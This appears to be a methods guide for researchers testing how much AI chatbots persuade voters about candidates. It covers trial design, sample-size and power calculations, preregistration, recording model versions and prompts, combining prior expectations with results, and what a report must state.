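Showing everyone both the chatbot and the advertisement to save money can bias the comparison, because the first treatment affects answers after the second. Suppose the chatbot adds 3 points and the advertisement adds 1, and both effects last until the end of the survey. After the first treatment, the group that saw the chatbot first leads by 2 points. After the second, both groups have gained 4 points, so there is no difference between them. Averaging the two rounds gives the chatbot an advantage of 1 point,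 half its true advantage.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the average is correct only if the carryover is the same on average in both orders. They endorse within-subject designs when researchers can justify that assumption, but advise against relying on a statistical test for unequal carryover because the test easily misses it. The assumption is hard to justify in persuasion trials because persuasion is meant to last.

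### Direction, follow-up and action

The team should randomly assign participants to a chatbot for the candidate or one for the rival. This avoids the problem in the November 2025 Yale trial, where each side's arguments reached a different audience. However, many participants will then talk to a chatbot that argues for the candidate they already support.

A trial of two chatbots arguing opposite sides can detect the gap between them without a control group, and the election trials had none. If each chatbot moves opinion 3 points toward its side, the gap is 6 points, and 141 people per group are enough to detect it. But estimating each chatbot's effect separately takes a control group and 565 people in each of the three groups.

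A follow-up survey needs far more people. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, the remaining effect is 1.2 points, and detecting it takes about 3,530 returning participants per group. If a third don't return, the team has to start with about 5,300 per group. With only 565 per group at the start, the follow-up would have a power of about 15%, so a result near zero wouldn't show that the effect had vanished.

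If the outcome is an action, such as signing up for the candidate's emails, the team needs to calculate the sample size separately. If 10% of the control group would sign up and the chatbot raises this to 15%, the trial needs about 680 people per group to detect the difference. The team can't reduce that number by adjusting for an earlier answer to the same question, because there isn't one. The sign-up has to be real to be informative, so the study would be helping an actual campaign.

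### Fixing the plan

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states the main outcome, the comparisons and the sample size. Different analyses of one trial can give conflicting results, as the opinion scale and the share of supporters did in the second Yale trial, and without a plan a team could choose which to report after seeing both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* reports the share of supporters as its main result partly because its plan specified that measure.

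The plan should also define the subgroups, including which answers count as opposition and whether independents who lean towards a party are grouped with it. A team that tests ten independent subgroup differences has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result even if none of the differences exists.

A preregistered trial can include unplanned analyses as long as the report labels them as unplanned. Hackenburg and colleagues first compared effects on opinion and signing in an exploratory analysis, then preregistered the same comparison for their second experiment. The lack of correlation between the two effects is more credible because they found it again in the planned test.

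### Recording the chatbot

A commercial chatbot may change or disappear after a trial, whereas an advertisement can be shown again years later. In the British trials, the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o with the same name differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the effect the team expects.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, asked a panel of experts to vote on what studies should report and kept the 14 items that more than two-thirds supported. These items include the exact model version, the date of access, the settings and the full instructions. How researchers access the model also matters, because a company's website may add hidden instructions that direct access through software does not. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) gives similar advice for political science and recommends putting these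 details in the main text where possible.

Transcripts did not get enough votes for the core checklist, so they are optional. They matter more in a persuasion trial, because the chatbot writes a different treatment for each participant and nobody can check its claims without them. Publishing them takes extra work, since researchers first have to remove personal details.

The team will probably try several prompts before the trial. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends reporting how researchers arrived at the final prompt, what they changed and how the changes affected the output. A team that reports all this can still pick the prompt that gives the result it wants. Fixing the prompt in the preregistered plan does more to prevent that.

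### Combining the expectation with the result

Suppose the budget shrinks and the team can afford only about 104 people per group. The team finds an effect of 8 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the interval runs from 3 to 13. The result is significant but well above the expected 3 points.

In such a small trial, only estimates above 4.9 points reach significance. If the true effect were 3, about 22% of trials would do so, and their estimates would average 6.3 points. A reader who sees only the significant result will probably overestimate the chatbot. Combining the result with the expectation corrects for this by weighting each according to its precision:

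updated estimate = (m/s² + b/SE²)/(1/s² + 1/SE²),

where m is the expected effect, s is its standard deviation, b is the trial's estimate and SE is its standard error. The numbers give

(3/4 + 8/6.25)/(1/4 + 1/6.25) = 2.03/0.41 ≈ 5.

The updated estimate has a standard deviation of 1.6, so the effect probably lies between 2 and 8 points. The expectation gets 61% of the weight because it was more precise than the trial. If the team had found the same 8 points with the planned 565 people per group, the standard error would have been 1.07 and the updated estimate would have been 6.9.

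The calculation is only as reliable as the expectation used in it. The next table shows the calculation under different expectations for the same result of 8 points with a standard error of 2.5.

| Expectation before the trial | Standard deviation | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, from campaign contact late in general elections | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 points, the team's choice | 2 | 5.0 |
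| 3 points, held less firmly | 5 | 7.0 |
| 9.4 points, from British policy issues | 2 | 8.9 |

The first expectation reduces the result to almost nothing, but it comes from votes in ordinary life, while the trial measures ratings minutes after a conversation. Its tiny standard deviation describes uncertainty about the average campaign's effect, not a chatbot's effect in a survey. The last expectation makes a surprising result look normal because it is based on policy opinions, which move further than opinions of candidates.

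An inflated expectation also leads a team to plan too small a trial. A team that expected an effect of 10 points would recruit 51 people per group. If the true effect were 3 points, the trial would have about 13% power, and any significant positive estimate would be at least 7 points, which would seem to confirm the inflated expectation.

Baselines from older media may not apply to chatbots, which is a reason to widen the expectation for a trial but not to drop it. An advertisement can't answer questions, and models change faster than researchers can test them. The results from Canada and Poland were also well above the range for advertisements. If the expectation has a standard deviation of 5 points, the updated estimate rises to 7, much closer to the trial's own result. Ignoring the baseline would mean treating an effect of 30 points as no less plausible than one of 3 before the trial,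 which no experiment on candidates supports.

The objection is also weaker now that there are enough chatbot trials to base the expectation on. But basing it on them doesn't protect against flaws the trials share. If 3 of the 8 points come from participants trying to please the researchers, the formula counts those 3 points as persuasion, because a standard error reflects only chance variation.

The team should publish the estimate from its trial alone beside the updated one. Later researchers may start from a different expectation, and a meta-analysis that pooled updated estimates would count the old evidence again in every study.

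### What a report must state

For others to compare the effect with a baseline or another trial, the report needs to give:

- the question's wording, the ends of the scale, and the effect with its standard error;
- each group's size, mean and standard deviation, before and after the conversation;
- the share of participants who started as opponents, and how the researchers defined them;
- when and where the trial took place, how it recruited and paid people, and how many left each group;
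- what the control group and any comparator did, and for how long;
- how the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued, and what participants knew about its aim;
- when participants answered, and how many returned for any follow-up;
- the exact model, dates, settings and instructions, and how often the chatbot refused to persuade;
- the expected effect and the planned analyses, with any later additions labelled.
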